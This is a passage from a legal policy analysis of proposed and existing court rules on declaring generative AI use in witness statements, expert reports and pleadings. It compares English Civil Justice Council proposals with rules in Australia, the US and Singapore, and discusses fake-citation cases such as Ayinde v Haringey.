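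The lack of well-known judgments about the declaration is weak evidence that it has not caused much satellite litigation, which APIL feared would happen in England. If parties were constantly challenging each other's statements about AI, some of those disputes would probably have led to such judgments by now. But the lack of judgments does not show that witnesses are obeying the rule. Many may sign the standard wording without thinking about it, and their opponents usually have no way of knowing.

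Fabricated citations come to light much more easily. Bell counted at least 23 further Australian cases in the two years after the first. In *The year that was* (2026), Bell reported that an international database had about 55 cases from Australia by February 2026, the third-highest total of any country. Those figures cover the whole country and don't measure how often AI has changed a witness's account.

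Bell's own review has not produced much public information either. *Use of Generative AI* (Bell, 2025) invited lawyers to comment by 18 December 2025. In his February speech, Bell called the suggestions diverse and some of them very useful, but he expected the note to remain "broadly unchanged" and thought an updated version was likely in March. In June, the UNSW centre still listed the note as under review, and in September Williams and colleagues described the same requirements as before. The only amendments so far appear to be those Bell made in January 2025, before the rule took effect.

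### The Federal Court asks for disclosure instead of a denial

The Federal Court of Australia, which also sits in Sydney, chose a lighter rule. In April 2026 its Chief Justice issued the *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (Mortimer, 2026), which opens in favour of "the beneficial use of technology". According to Williams and colleagues, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare an affidavit, an expert report or other evidence must say so at the start of the document, and explain where and how they used it. The person responsible for an affidavit or witness statement must also make sure that it reflects the witness's own recollection, knowledge and experience. If nobody used AI, the document does not have to mention it.

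Suppose the solicitor in the warehouse fire case has a chatbot lightly edit the supervisor's answer, then checks the edit against the recording and restores every "I think". This breaks the rule in New South Wales because the software rephrased the evidence, even if the result is accurate. In the Federal Court, the solicitor could apparently use the edited text if the affidavit began by explaining what the chatbot had done. The other side could then ask about the original words.

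The Federal Court's rule is better for honest witnesses, particularly those who need help to write, and the judge learns more from a disclosure than from a denial. But the rule is probably a weaker deterrent, because a dishonest witness only has to leave something out, whereas in New South Wales they have to put a false statement in the affidavit. Disclosure can also count against the person who makes it, as it did for Jason and Lucie Godwin.

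The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) went further on 14 May, after a review by the Victorian Law Reform Commission. People may use AI to prepare court documents if they follow the court's practice note, and they do not have to disclose this unless the court asks. But they must be ready to identify the parts that AI produced and explain how they checked them. A judge who suspects nothing will not ask, so this rule offers the least protection against unnoticed changes.

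Both of these courts give people a reason to keep their drafts and chats. Williams and colleagues say that, in practice, the Federal Court's approach requires users to keep a record of the tool, the prompts and the output. In New South Wales, Bell imposed that duty only on experts, so a witness who truthfully says that AI did not write their statement does not have to keep anything that could prove it.

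## Expert reports: explaining the use of AI

Unlike experts in New South Wales, experts in England and Wales do not need the court's permission to use AI. Kennedys' *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses* notes that Part 35 of the CPR contains no specific guidance on using AI. The Civil Justice Council wants to leave experts free to use it as long as they explain what they did with it. The Council has never proposed that experts declare that they have not used AI, although some press reports said that this requirement would apply to them too.

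### What an expert owes the court

A party needs the court's permission to rely on an expert, such as a surgeon, engineer or accountant. PD 35 turns the expert's overriding duty to the court into more specific obligations, and *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Academy of Experts, summarises them. The evidence must be the expert's independent product, uninfluenced by the pressures of litigation. The expert must give objective opinions and consider all the material facts, including those that count against their opinion. They must also say when a question is outside their expertise or when they cannot reach a definite view.

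Experts must also explain how they reached their conclusions. PD 35 requires them to list in their reports the literature and other material they relied on, and to summarise the range of opinion if others in the field might disagree. If they used a test or measurement that somebody else carried out, they must state who did it, what qualifications that person had and whether the expert supervised the work. The other side can put written questions to the expert, and the court can order the opposing experts to meet and write down what they disagree about.

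The requirement about tests is the closest thing in PD 35 to a rule on AI. Nobody expects a structural engineer to crush concrete samples personally. The court can accept the laboratory's figures because it knows where they came from and because another engineer can repeat the test on samples from the same wall. Much the same applies to software that sorts data for an accountant, but not to a fact witness's memory, which nobody can retest in that way. The Civil Justice Council therefore said that an expert's evidence "may properly include AI generated material", provided that the expert identifies and explains it.

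This works well for a calculation but less well for some other kinds of expert evidence. A psychiatrist who examines a claimant, or a social worker who assesses a parent, reports what that person said and did, which no later expert can observe. To that extent these experts are fact witnesses, and AI can alter their accounts in the same ways.

*UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) describes an English family case of this kind, *Cornwall Council v M* [2026] EWFC 306. An independent social worker, instructed as an expert, had used Copilot to help produce a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for the children, and a later addendum. The judge, who found that AI had influenced a significant part of the report, could not give the evidence much weight. The CJC's proposals would not change the family courts' own rules, but civil judges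 also hear from experts who have interviewed people.

An expert's opinion must be their own, even where another expert could repeat the analysis. James McCreath, a barrister quoted by RICS, the surveyors' professional body, told experts that they could use AI for a first draft of complex factual material. He said they still had to check the detail because "the court cares about what you think".

### Kohls v Ellison

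The American case of *Kohls v Ellison* concerned a Minnesota law against spreading deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) to influence an election. Two people asked the federal court to block the law as a breach of free speech. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended it with declarations from two professors. One, Jeff Hancock of Stanford University, gave evidence about AI and misinformation.

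According to Super Lawyers' *How AI Evidence Is Changing Expert Testimony*, Hancock's declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and misattributed a third. He had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft it. He explained that he had left himself reminders to add references, and that the model had apparently filled the gaps with invented ones. He did not check them before signing the declaration under penalty of perjury.

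On 10 January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded Hancock's evidence and refused to let the state file a replacement. She thought his explanation plausible and did not object to experts using AI for research. But Hancock normally used software to check the references in his academic articles, and she expected at least as much care with sworn evidence. She thought the false references had destroyed his credibility, so she disregarded the whole declaration, not just the sentences that relied on them. She wrote that he had "fallen victim to the siren call of relying too heavily on AI". Kennedys' *AI* records that Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, later repeated that remark in a judgment on fake citations.

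The CJC cited *Kohls* as a case in which failure to disclose AI put false evidence before a court. It apparently took the example from the *Expert Witness Survey 2025* by Bond Solon, which trains expert witnesses, since both documents misspell the defendant's name as "Elison". The case supports a duty to check more strongly than it supports a duty to disclose. Even if Hancock had declared that GPT-4o helped him with the drafting, the articles would still not have existed. A declaration might have prompted the other side to look them up, but it discovered the problem without one.

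General knowledge of the subject would not have been enough either, since Hancock was working in his own field. Mosby (2026), in *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*, a case note for the Expert Witness Institute, warns experts not to assume that they will spot mistakes "by eye" just because they know the field.

AI can introduce errors even when it is used only for clerical work. In *Concord v Anthropic*, a California copyright case that Super Lawyers compares with *Kohls*, the AI company Anthropic relied on a report by one of its own data scientists. Its lawyers had used its model, Claude, to format a reference to a real article, and Claude got the title and authors wrong. Formatting is on the CJC's list of administrative uses, so an expert in an English case might not have had to mention it.

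A New York case, *Matter of Weber* (2024), provides a stronger argument for disclosure. Mosby describes it in *How not to use AI in expert evidence*. An expert in fiduciary services (looking after other people's money) had used Copilot to cross-check calculations, but could not remember what he had asked it or explain how it had reached its answer. The judge put a simple investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different figures. Nobody could repeat the expert's check without knowing his question, so it added nothing to his evidence.

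### How many experts use AI

Bond Solon ran its survey online from 1 to 22 September 2025, in association with the Law Society Gazette. Of the 525 experts who took part, 106 (20%) said they had used AI in their role as an expert witness, up from 9.31% a year earlier. Almost nine in ten wanted specific guidance on AI.

The CJC relied on these figures, but they are only a rough guide. *Groundbreaking research finds 31,000 expert witnesses working in UK* (Hilborne, 2026) reports an estimate, commissioned by the Expert Witness Institute, that the UK has 31,000 expert witnesses, about 7,500 of whom do the work regularly. A random sample of 525 would be large enough to represent those regulars reasonably well, but Bond Solon's respondents chose to take part. Of these respondents, 71% worked in medicine or healthcare and only seven were accountants. The Institute's research put medical practitioners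 at 40% of the workforce. However, it counted therapists separately, so doctors may not be as over-represented in the survey as the two percentages suggest.

A bigger weakness is that the survey question did not define AI. Some experts who answered yes were thinking of Google, Grammarly or dictation software, and others who use the same products no doubt answered no. One of the 106 wrote, "I have not used it, but I am sure I will." The share has probably risen a good deal since September 2025, because it had doubled in the previous year.

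The experts' descriptions of how they used AI are more informative than the percentage. Most had used it for research. Others used it to rephrase paragraphs, check calculations or summarise long statements, and one said it helped them write a more detailed report despite dyslexia. One expert tried AI on a large batch of documents that lawyers had sent late, and decided it was not an appropriate tool for experts. Another typed bullet points while taking information from parents and had AI turn them into sentences. That expert said they never used AI for analysis and probably thought this use was harmless, but turning notes into sentences can alter what the parents said.

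Bond Solon also asked about a real case in which a solicitor had insisted, as a condition of the job, on giving one of its clients a draft expert report written by AI. Most respondents said they would have refused, but 71 (14%) would have accepted. The Law Society Gazette reports that Mr Justice Waksman, speaking at Bond Solon's conference in November 2025, called the solicitor's conduct "a gross breach of duty" and was troubled that 14% would have accepted. AI was not really the problem, because a report the solicitor had drafted by hand would have been no more the expert's own independent work.

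### The February proposal

In the interim report, the CJC proposed to amend paragraph 3.3 of PD 35, which contains the expert's statement of truth. Experts would have to explain any use of AI and identify the tools, except for administrative uses such as transcription. Apart from *Kohls*, the CJC's main reason was that secret use could upset the "level playing field between experts". It did not elaborate, but presumably it had in mind a case where one expert reads 4,000 documents, the other has software summarise them, and the judge compares their conclusions without knowing that one relied on summaries.

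The proposed wording would have required experts to explain more uses of AI than the CJC's reasoning supported. The CJC said it was difficult to see why an expert should necessarily disclose using AI for research or to extract material from a large set of documents. But neither use is administrative, so the expert would have had to explain both.

The Law Society endorsed the proposal, according to CMS. The Bar Council worried that experts would have to explain their use of AI without guidance on how much detail to give. This concern was reasonable, because both "I used ChatGPT for research" and a 40-page record of every prompt could count as an explanation. Since the explanation would have been tied to the statement of truth, a nervous expert would probably have given the longer one. The civil experts in Bond Solon's survey charged an average of £253.73 an hour for writing reports, so four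 extra hours documenting AI use would cost the client about £1,000.

The Expert Witness Institute raised a different difficulty when it asked its members for their views. In *Civil Justice Council Consultation on Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, Mosby (2026) asked what an expert should do if guidance for experts, like guidance for lawyers, were left to professional bodies, and two bodies they belonged to gave inconsistent guidance. Experts come from dozens of professions, and some, such as accident investigators, may have no regulator at all, so the case for a single rule is stronger for experts than for barristers and solicitors. The Institute's own advice is fairly permissive. The Institute calls generative AI extremely useful for research, but tells experts to verify the results and avoid any tool they do not fully understand.

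The Academy of Experts had already published a partial answer to the Bar Council on 30 January 2026, less than three weeks before the interim report. Under its guidance, how much experts should explain depends on the risk. Experts must not hand the whole job to AI, because that would breach their duty. Using AI to write part of the opinion, or for analysis the opinion will depend on, is high-risk. An expert who does this should tell the instructing lawyers beforehand, make sure neither they nor the client object, and keep the prompts. Using AI for research, summaries and grammar checks is usually low-risk, and the expert may not need to disclose it but should be ready to explain it in cross-examination.

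Under the guidance, the same activity can also fall into different risk categories. Research is low-risk for an expert who knows the subject but may be high-risk for one who does not. The Academy tells experts to use the latest version of a tool. That makes sense at the start of a case, but an expert who changes version halfway through may be unable to repeat the earlier work.

### What the CJC recommended in October

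The final report still proposes that experts explain their use of AI, but in fewer circumstances. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the CJC wants a specific declaration where AI has generated or influenced the substantive content of an expert's report. The declaration must be detailed enough for the other parties and the court to see that the evidence is "scrutinised and tested effectively", in the words quoted by Legal Futures. Fact witnesses, by contrast, would have to declare that AI had neither generated nor influenced the content of their statements.

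The change in the test matters most for uses that fall between spell-checking and analysis. The results below are a reading of the two versions, since no rule exists yet:

| What the expert used AI for | February proposal | October recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling | No explanation | No declaration |
| Finding articles, which the expert then read | Explanation | Probably no declaration, if the opinion rests on the articles |
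| Arguing against a draft opinion | Explanation | Declaration if the exchange changed the report |
| Turning interview notes into sentences | Explanation | Declaration |
| Sorting the data behind the opinion | Explanation | Declaration |

One of Bond Solon's respondents used ChatGPT as a "debating board" to challenge their own opinions, and never to create content. AI arguably didn't influence the report's content if the expert kept the same opinion for the same reasons, but it did if ChatGPT raised an objection that the expert then answered in the report. Answering that objection probably made the report better.

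Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers are unsure what "influencing" means and fear it could cover even routine preparation and research. That uncertainty is much less serious for experts than for fact witnesses, because an expert who is unsure can describe what they did, while a fact witness who guesses wrongly makes a false declaration.

The CJC also retreated from its proposal that experts should always identify their tools. In a speech reported by So, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the working group's deputy chair, explained that the declaration may include the methodology and confirmation that AI was appropriate for the purpose. It would name the tool only "exceptionally although not always". The interim report had already noted that naming tools might make people think responsibility had moved from the person to the product. A tool's name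 also gives the court very little information by itself, because two experts can use the same version of Copilot with different degrees of care.

According to So, the CJC wants to include the requirement in a revision of the 2014 *Guidance for the Instruction of Experts in Civil Claims*. The revised guidance would be a sensible place for worked examples, which would address the Bar Council's concern better than another general phrase about sufficient detail.

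### Ten thousand invoices

An invented case gives an idea of what enough detail might mean. A building company accuses its former finance director of charging private spending, including work on his house, to the company. Its expert, an accountant, has 10,000 invoices to go through and uses an AI tool to sort them. The accountant could write:

> "I used AI to help me analyse the invoices. I reviewed the results and am satisfied that they are accurate. My opinion remains my own."

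Every word of this may be true, but the director's lawyers can do nothing with it. They cannot tell whether the tool treated the lease on a van that the director also drove at weekends as private. "Reviewed" might mean that the accountant read 10,000 invoices or glanced at a total. Adding the name of the tool would hardly improve matters. A better declaration would say:

> "I used an AI tool to sort 10,000 invoices into 'business', 'private' and 'unclear'. Appendix C contains my instructions, including the definition of 'private'. The tool classed 9,300 as business, 420 as private and 280 as unclear. I read all 700 that it classed as private or unclear, and made my own decision on each. I found that 60 of the 'private' invoices were for business and 90 of the 'unclear' ones were private. I also read 500 of the 'business' invoices, chosen at random, and found five that were private. My total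 is therefore 455 private invoices, worth £612,000. I have not estimated how many private invoices remain among the 8,800 that I did not read. Appendix D lists every invoice with the tool's classification and, where I read it, mine."

This explanation is under 150 words long, and the other side can test nearly all of it. The director's own accountant can dispute the definition of "private", reread the 455 invoices or take a new sample from the 8,800.

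The declaration also lets the court work out whether any error is likely to make the claim too high or too low. The accountant read every invoice in the £612,000, so the tool cannot have inflated the figure directly, although its labels may have influenced the accountant in doubtful cases. Without that check, the claim would have wrongly included 60 of the 420 invoices that the tool called private, or one in seven. The tool also missed five private invoices in the sample of 500, or 1%, which suggests about 88 more among those that nobody read. Because the sample contained so few, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 200. The company's claim is therefore probably a little low, which does not disadvantage the director. If the director's expert had produced the same total by the same method, the shortfall would favour the expert's own client, and the judge would want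 to know a lot more about it.

The tool's name is not essential here, because the accountant read the invoices instead of relying on the tool's answers alone. It would matter if the accountant had accepted the tool's classification of all 10,000 invoices. The other side would then need the name, version and settings to try to repeat the exercise, and might still get a different result, as the New York judge did with Copilot.

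Whether the accountant needs to explain the use of AI also depends on what the accountant claims to have found. If AI had only helped to find one invoice from a roofer, the invoice itself would be the evidence, and nobody would need to know how it was found. In remarks reproduced in Local Government Lawyer's *Seven key insights*, Lord Justice Birss said that nobody laboriously explains a word search, but that if someone states that these are the only important documents in a collection, the search technique matters and they would need to disclose it. By giving a total, the accountant is likewise claiming that no relevant invoices are missing.

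### The advice to disclose now

In November 2026, shortly after the final report came out, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith told experts at Bond Solon's annual conference in Westminster not to wait for a rule. According to So, she said they could expect searching questions in cross-examination if they failed to disclose AI that might "directly or even indirectly generate or influence" their evidence. "Indirectly" seems to go beyond the wording of the recommendation, and would probably cover the expert with the debating board.

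She advised experts to ask the solicitor, when instructions arrive, whether they may use AI at all, since data protection, intellectual property or regulatory rules might prevent it. If the instructions do not mention AI, the expert should raise it and discuss the intended use. An accountant who did this would learn, before uploading the invoices to a public chatbot, that they were confidential.

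She was most concerned about "the erosion of independent judgment", by which she meant experts outsourcing their opinions to AI. A declaration can only partly guard against this, because an expert who has come to rely on AI may sincerely believe the opinion is their own. Cross-examination is a better test, since the expert has to defend the reasoning without help.

The speech is not binding, but experts have good reason to follow it. A report signed this winter may not come to trial until late 2027 or later, and the rule could be in force by then. An expert who has not kept the prompts will find it hard to reconstruct them in the witness box.

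## Pleadings and legal arguments: why lawyers need not declare AI use

Under the CJC's proposals, lawyers need not declare that they used AI to prepare statements of case, skeleton arguments or other documents that present a case, such as chronologies, lists of issues and case summaries. A solicitor may have AI draft a whole claim without declaring it, while an accountant instructed by that solicitor must explain how they used AI to sort invoices. In the February version, the only condition for the lawyers' exemption was that the document named the lawyer taking professional responsibility for it.

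### A name instead of a declaration

The CJC's main reason for not requiring a declaration was that lawyers are already responsible for what they file. Its interim report cites the conduct rules of the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). These rules require lawyers to act with honesty and integrity towards the court, and forbid them to mislead it or put forward a point that is not properly arguable. A lawyer who relies on a fictitious case breaks these rules, regardless of what software produced it.

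The CJC also recognised that it would be hard to decide which uses of AI a lawyer should declare. It expected lawyers to use AI to summarise background material, put events in order and produce appendices, often with software they already had. But members of its working group had "different views" on whether legal research tools should concern them at all, even when the results went into a skeleton argument. Opposing lawyers would probably disagree too, and the group feared that their disputes would take up the court's time.

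Garfield Law, an English firm, uses an AI platform to write simple court documents, including particulars of claim, in which a claimant sets out their case. A declaration that AI wrote the document would be the same every time, so a judge would learn little from it. The judge needs to know which solicitor to contact if something is wrong, and the SRA requires the firm to designate regulated solicitors who remain accountable.

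This reasoning suits skeleton arguments better than statements of case. A skeleton argument relies mostly on law that the judge can look up. A statement of case also alleges facts, which usually come from the client, and AI can exaggerate those as easily as it can exaggerate a witness's account. In the warehouse fire example, "sort of nodded" could become an allegation that Dave "acknowledged the warning". This would matter little at trial, because the supervisor would have to give evidence. But at earlier hearings, CPR rule 32.6 lets a party rely on a statement of case as evidence if it is verified by a statement of truth. The CJC listed "assertions of fact" among the uses of AI that a declaration might cover, but concluded that naming a lawyer was enough.

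### The invented cases in *Ayinde v Haringey*

Frederick Ayinde was homeless and had chronic kidney disease, but the London Borough of Haringey decided that he was not in priority need of housing. He slept on park benches and friends' sofas, and in July 2024 he had a heart attack. A county court judge quashed the council's decision that August, but the council did not respond when Ayinde asked for temporary accommodation. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, then brought a judicial review on his behalf, claiming that the council had acted unlawfully. The centre's barrister was Sarah Forey.

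In *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), Mr Justice Ritchie recorded that the written grounds for the claim cited five cases that did not exist. One was *R (El Gendi) v Camden* [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), which has an ordinary-looking reference. The grounds cited genuine cases too, so a reader who checked one or two might have found nothing wrong. They also misstated the law by suggesting that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 obliged the council to house Mr Ayinde, when it only gives councils a discretion.

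The grounds were dated 28 August 2024, and nobody seems to have challenged them for almost six months. In October a deputy High Court judge allowed the claim to proceed and ordered the council to house Mr Ayinde in the meantime. The council might have spotted the false cases if it had prepared a defence, but it ignored the court's orders and never filed one. In February 2025, someone who had apparently just joined the council asked for copies of the cases.

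The law centre did not send any. In an email quoted in Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error*, it called the wrong citations "cosmetic errors", offered "some concessions" over them, and said it hoped the council was not raising technicalities to avoid serious legal research. The council applied for a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers personally pay costs that their conduct has caused. To make the order, the court must find that the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, that this caused unnecessary costs, and that it is just to make the lawyer pay.

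At the hearing on 3 April 2025, Mr Justice Ritchie barred the council from defending the claim because of its "wholesale breach of court orders", and assessed the costs it owed Mr Ayinde at £13,500. Turning to the lawyers, he rejected Ms Forey's explanation that she kept a digital list of cases and had "dragged and dropped" the references from it. He ordered her and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each, and referred the matter to their regulators. According to the New Law Journal (2025), he could not make a finding that AI was to blame, but called it "wholly improper" to put fake cases in a pleading.

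He also referred the case under the Hamid jurisdiction, the court's power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe to it. Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in "fake cases" judicial review* (2025) explains that the next hearing, on 23 May, focused on whether to start contempt proceedings. Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Johnson gave the High Court's judgment on 6 June, deciding *Ayinde* together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* [2025] EWHC 1383 (Admin).

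In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing two companies in the Qatar National Bank group over a financing agreement. He and his solicitor, Mr Hussain, had made witness statements that relied on authorities that did not exist, did not contain the quoted passages or did not support the point they were cited for. Mr Al-Haroun accepted responsibility and said that he had used publicly available AI tools, among other sources. Mr Hussain had relied on his client's research without checking it.

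The court said that freely available tools such as ChatGPT "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". Models have improved much since then, but fewer errors can make lawyers careless. A lawyer who has checked 50 citations and found them all correct may not check the next one. The court also said that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. That duty applies however good the software is. The court told regulators and the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that lawyers know and follow their duties.

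### What a court can do to the lawyer

The court set out its powers in rough order of severity. It can publicly criticise the lawyer, make an ordinary or wasted costs order, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator, start contempt proceedings or ask the police to consider a criminal investigation. In choosing between them, it considers whether the lawyer has given a truthful explanation, how the false material affected the case, and what the lawyer did to limit the damage. It must also deal with the case justly and at proportionate cost. Striking out is the least suitable of these powers when the client is blameless. In *Ayinde*, it would have punished a sick man, whose claim was strong, for his lawyers' mistake.

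Ms Forey still denied using generative AI, and told the court that the legal principles in her document were sound and that other cases supported them. The court found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them, partly because she was very junior, there were doubts about her supervision, and her regulator already had the case. The court also referred Mr Amadigwe, the law centre's solicitor, to his regulator. Mr Hussain faced a referral too, but the court did not think his conduct met the threshold for contempt, probably partly because he had admitted what happened.

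Neither case strongly supports requiring a declaration about AI. Ms Forey told two courts that she had not used it, so she would presumably have declared the same in August 2024. A declaration might have helped more in *Al-Haroun*. If Mr Hussain had needed to say whether anyone had used AI for the research, he would have had to ask his client, and the answer might have made him look up the cases, although he already had a duty to do so.

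### Two large firms in 2026

*Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun* involved small legal teams with few people to check their work. Two incidents in 2026 made it harder to believe that false citations come mainly from struggling practices. CMS reports that in April the American firm Sullivan & Cromwell told a federal bankruptcy court that a document it had prepared contained several hallucinations. In May a court identified the law firm Pinsent Masons as having relied on AI-generated content that included hallucinations. The firm then relied on an AI-generated letter explaining the error.

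The two incidents weaken the CJC's case for relying on professional duties. Everyone at the firms involved knew, or should have known, that chatbots invent cases, and by May 2026 English lawyers had had almost a year to read *Ayinde*. Large penalties for filing false citations are a weak deterrent to people who believe their citations are real. However, two incidents cannot show how often large firms make such mistakes, and these firms produce far more documents than a law centre does.

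The letter from Pinsent Masons supports the case for disclosure more strongly than the original error does. A court that asks for an explanation wants to hear from someone who has investigated what went wrong. If AI wrote the letter, the judge may reasonably wonder whether anyone investigated the error. It would have been sensible to tell the court about the use of AI in the letter, whether or not a general rule required it.

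### American judges who want to know in advance

Some American courts require lawyers to disclose AI use when they file a document. The CJC quotes the local civil rules of the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, dated 3 September 2024. Under these rules, anyone who prepares a brief (a written legal argument) with generative AI must say so on the first page, under the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence". They must also identify the parts that AI helped to prepare if the judge tells them to.

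Magistrate Judge José Arteaga, of the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, asks for much more. His order of 15 May 2025 applies to every document that a lawyer or unrepresented party files in his cases. Anyone who used generative AI must disclose this, identify precisely which portions contain generated content, name the tool and explain how they used it. They must also certify that they have verified every citation to the law and to the evidence. Judge Arteaga may fine those who do not comply, or refer a lawyer to the state bar.

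A lawyer who has worked on a document properly will find it difficult to say which portions AI wrote. Suppose a barrister asks AI for an outline, writes the argument, has AI shorten it and then rewrites half of the shorter version. Few of the final sentences will be wholly the barrister's or wholly AI-generated. Judge Arteaga's requirement would be easiest to meet for a lawyer who pasted in three AI-written paragraphs unchanged, which is the use that should worry the judge most. The Texas rule avoids this problem at first, but it arises if the judge later asks which parts AI wrote.

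Singapore does not ask lawyers to volunteer that they have used AI. Its guide allows court users to prepare documents with generative AI but requires them to ensure accuracy. A court may ask someone who has used AI to declare that they followed the guide. English judges already have a similar option, although the CJC does not describe it that way. The judiciary's guidance of October 2025 says judges may sometimes need to remind lawyers of their obligations and confirm that the lawyers have independently verified any research or citations from a chatbot.

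| Court | What a lawyer who used AI must volunteer | What the judge may ask for later |
|---|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas | A notice on the first page of the brief | The parts that AI helped to prepare |
| Judge Arteaga in Pennsylvania | The use of AI, the portions it generated, the tool, how the lawyer used it, and a certificate that the citations are accurate | No further information under the order |
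| Singapore | Nothing | A declaration that the lawyer followed the guide |
| England and Wales, as the CJC proposed in February | Nothing about AI, only the responsible lawyer's name | Confirmation that the lawyer checked the research |

Singapore's approach places almost no burden on honest lawyers, but it helps only once somebody becomes suspicious. That is less of a problem for legal arguments than for witness statements, because anyone can look up a citation.

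The CJC found no international consensus. It gave no evidence that the American rules had reduced the number of false citations, or that lawyers were obeying them. There seems to be no good published evidence on either point, even though the Texas rule is now more than two years old. A simple count of false citations would not show whether the rules work, since courts with strict rules may look harder for them. Not all American courts are moving towards restrictions. In January 2026 an advisory committee of the New York court system said that lawyers should not be barred outright from using AI to prepare court documents, according to Keckley (2026), in *NY Courts Open To Attys Using AI To Prep Filings*.

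### The case for telling the court anyway

The best argument for a general declaration starts with *Ayinde*, where false cases went unchallenged for six months. English courts depend on each side to check the other's work. If one side does not take part, as Haringey did not, the judge may be the only person left to notice a problem, usually with little time. If a lawyer declared that AI had helped with the research, the judge would know to look up the cases before relying on them. The CJC accepted this reasoning for people without lawyers, saying that a declaration might at least alert the court to inaccurate or fictitious material. It did not recommend one for lawyers because judges can rely on a lawyer's professional duties, although *Ayinde* and the Pinsent Masons incident give judges reason to rely on those duties a little less.

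A declaration could also make lawyers think before filing. It would give a supervising solicitor a reason to ask a trainee how they found a case, and the firm would have to track who was using which tools. Some errors are harder to find than invented cases. The CJC itself warned that language models reflect the mistakes and biases in their training data, and that lawyers may unwittingly repeat them in court documents. An argument can also cite ten real cases and leave out the one that goes against it. An opponent who knows that a lawyer used AI for the research may look for that omission.

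The Law Society leaned towards more transparency about lawyers' documents, according to CMS. The Law Society Gazette reports that the Society wanted clear rules for solicitors, with HM Courts & Tribunals Service, which runs the courts, involved as well as the CJC. The New Law Journal reports that the Society also asked ministers for a public consultation on AI across the justice system. Solicitors have good reasons to want clear rules. They are often responsible for a document that a barrister drafted as well as for their own work, as Mr Amadigwe was, and a standard question would make it easier to ask the barrister about AI.

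The Bar Council saw no need for new court rules on statements of case or skeleton arguments. Lawrence Akka KC, who chairs its IT panel, said that barristers already have duties not to mislead the court and to act with honesty and integrity, so they must carefully check anything that AI produces "for accuracy and completeness". The mention of completeness is useful because AI can omit relevant cases as well as invent them. But he only restates what barristers should do, and does not explain why so many lawyers have failed to do it or why another reminder would change that.

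The Bar Council nevertheless has the stronger argument about requiring lawyers to declare only whether they used AI. Judges learn less from such a declaration as more lawyers use AI. If nine out of ten skeleton arguments carry the same notice, the judge cannot give all nine special attention. The judge may also scrutinise the tenth too little, even though its author could have copied a false citation from someone else's document. Some lawyers would also declare AI use on every document to be safe, even where it only corrected the spelling.

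A certificate about checking would be more useful than one about AI. Judge Arteaga's order contains one, and New South Wales requires something similar for written submissions. Both apply only to people who used AI, so neither would have covered Ms Forey if, as she said, she had not used it. If every lawyer had to confirm that they had opened and read each case they cited, nobody would need to decide what counts as AI. The court could also ask for a link to or copy of each case. Supplying these would take a few minutes for a short document and perhaps several hours for a long one, but a lawyer who has done the research properly should already have the cases.

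Such a certificate would repeat an existing duty, and some lawyers would sign it without checking. It would still have made *Ayinde* much simpler, because even if Ms Forey had given the same account of the digital list, she would also have had to explain why she had certified reading five cases that did not exist.

### Using AI to search for documents

Lawyers have used software for years to find the documents they must disclose to the other side. In *Pyrrho Investments v MWB*, a 2016 High Court decision, Master Matthews accepted technology-assisted review. In such a review, lawyers typically mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software uses their choices to sort the rest. The lawyers then test samples of the results and correct the software if necessary.

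With newer tools, a lawyer can describe in a prompt what to look for, so the wording of the prompt matters. In the warehouse fire case, a request for "documents about the sprinklers" might miss a text message reading only "valve's off again, Dave". The CJC foresaw disputes over whether a party must hand over its prompts, show how it tested and refined them, and identify the sample documents it used. It also noted that people may check the tool only while they test it, after which documents can go to the other side without anyone reading them.

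The CJC nevertheless saw no pressing need for disclosure lists to include a section on AI. It had heard anecdotally that parties were cooperating, and knew of no dispute that had required a court to intervene. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a party rarely knows what a search has missed. Anyone can look for a case cited in a skeleton argument, but Dave's employer may be the only party that could find the text message. There is therefore more reason to explain AI searches than to declare that AI helped to write a skeleton argument.

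### What the CJC recommended for lawyers in October

The CJC's final report largely kept the February position on lawyers' own documents. Legal Futures quotes the CJC as saying that the starting point for regulating AI in court documents "should remain with legal representatives and their professional regulators". According to Local Government Lawyer, the report recommended no general declaration for statements of case, skeleton arguments or other advocacy documents.

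The CJC accepted that the existing duties need a clearer explanation. It wants the Civil Procedure Rule Committee to write a practice direction that brings together the courts' approach to accuracy, checking and responsibility when lawyers use AI, with guidance on the existing sanctions. Lawyers could then find the main points of *Ayinde* in the rules. The CJC also asked the regulators and the Legal Services Board, which oversees them, to explore joint guidance and to make sure that professional training covers responsible AI use. This partly meets what the Law Society wanted, although the joint guidance does not exist yet and the regulators do not have to agree on it.

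The practice direction may also give guidance on AI in document disclosure. This depends on a separate working group that is considering changes to Practice Direction 57AD, which governs disclosure in the Business and Property Courts. It would make sense for that group to deal with prompts and testing, because it can consider them with the rest of the document search.

The CJC also rejected a general requirement for lawyers to identify their AI tools. In February it had seen some value in showing that a lawyer had used a recognised and trusted model, but a tool's name shows little about how careful a lawyer or an expert has been.

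The final report also does not recommend requiring parties to ask a judge for permission to use AI when they prepare documents for civil proceedings, as Carolino notes in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026). Such a requirement would have been hard to defend for skeleton arguments, since a lawyer might have spent longer asking for permission than writing the document without AI.

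## People without lawyers and small claims

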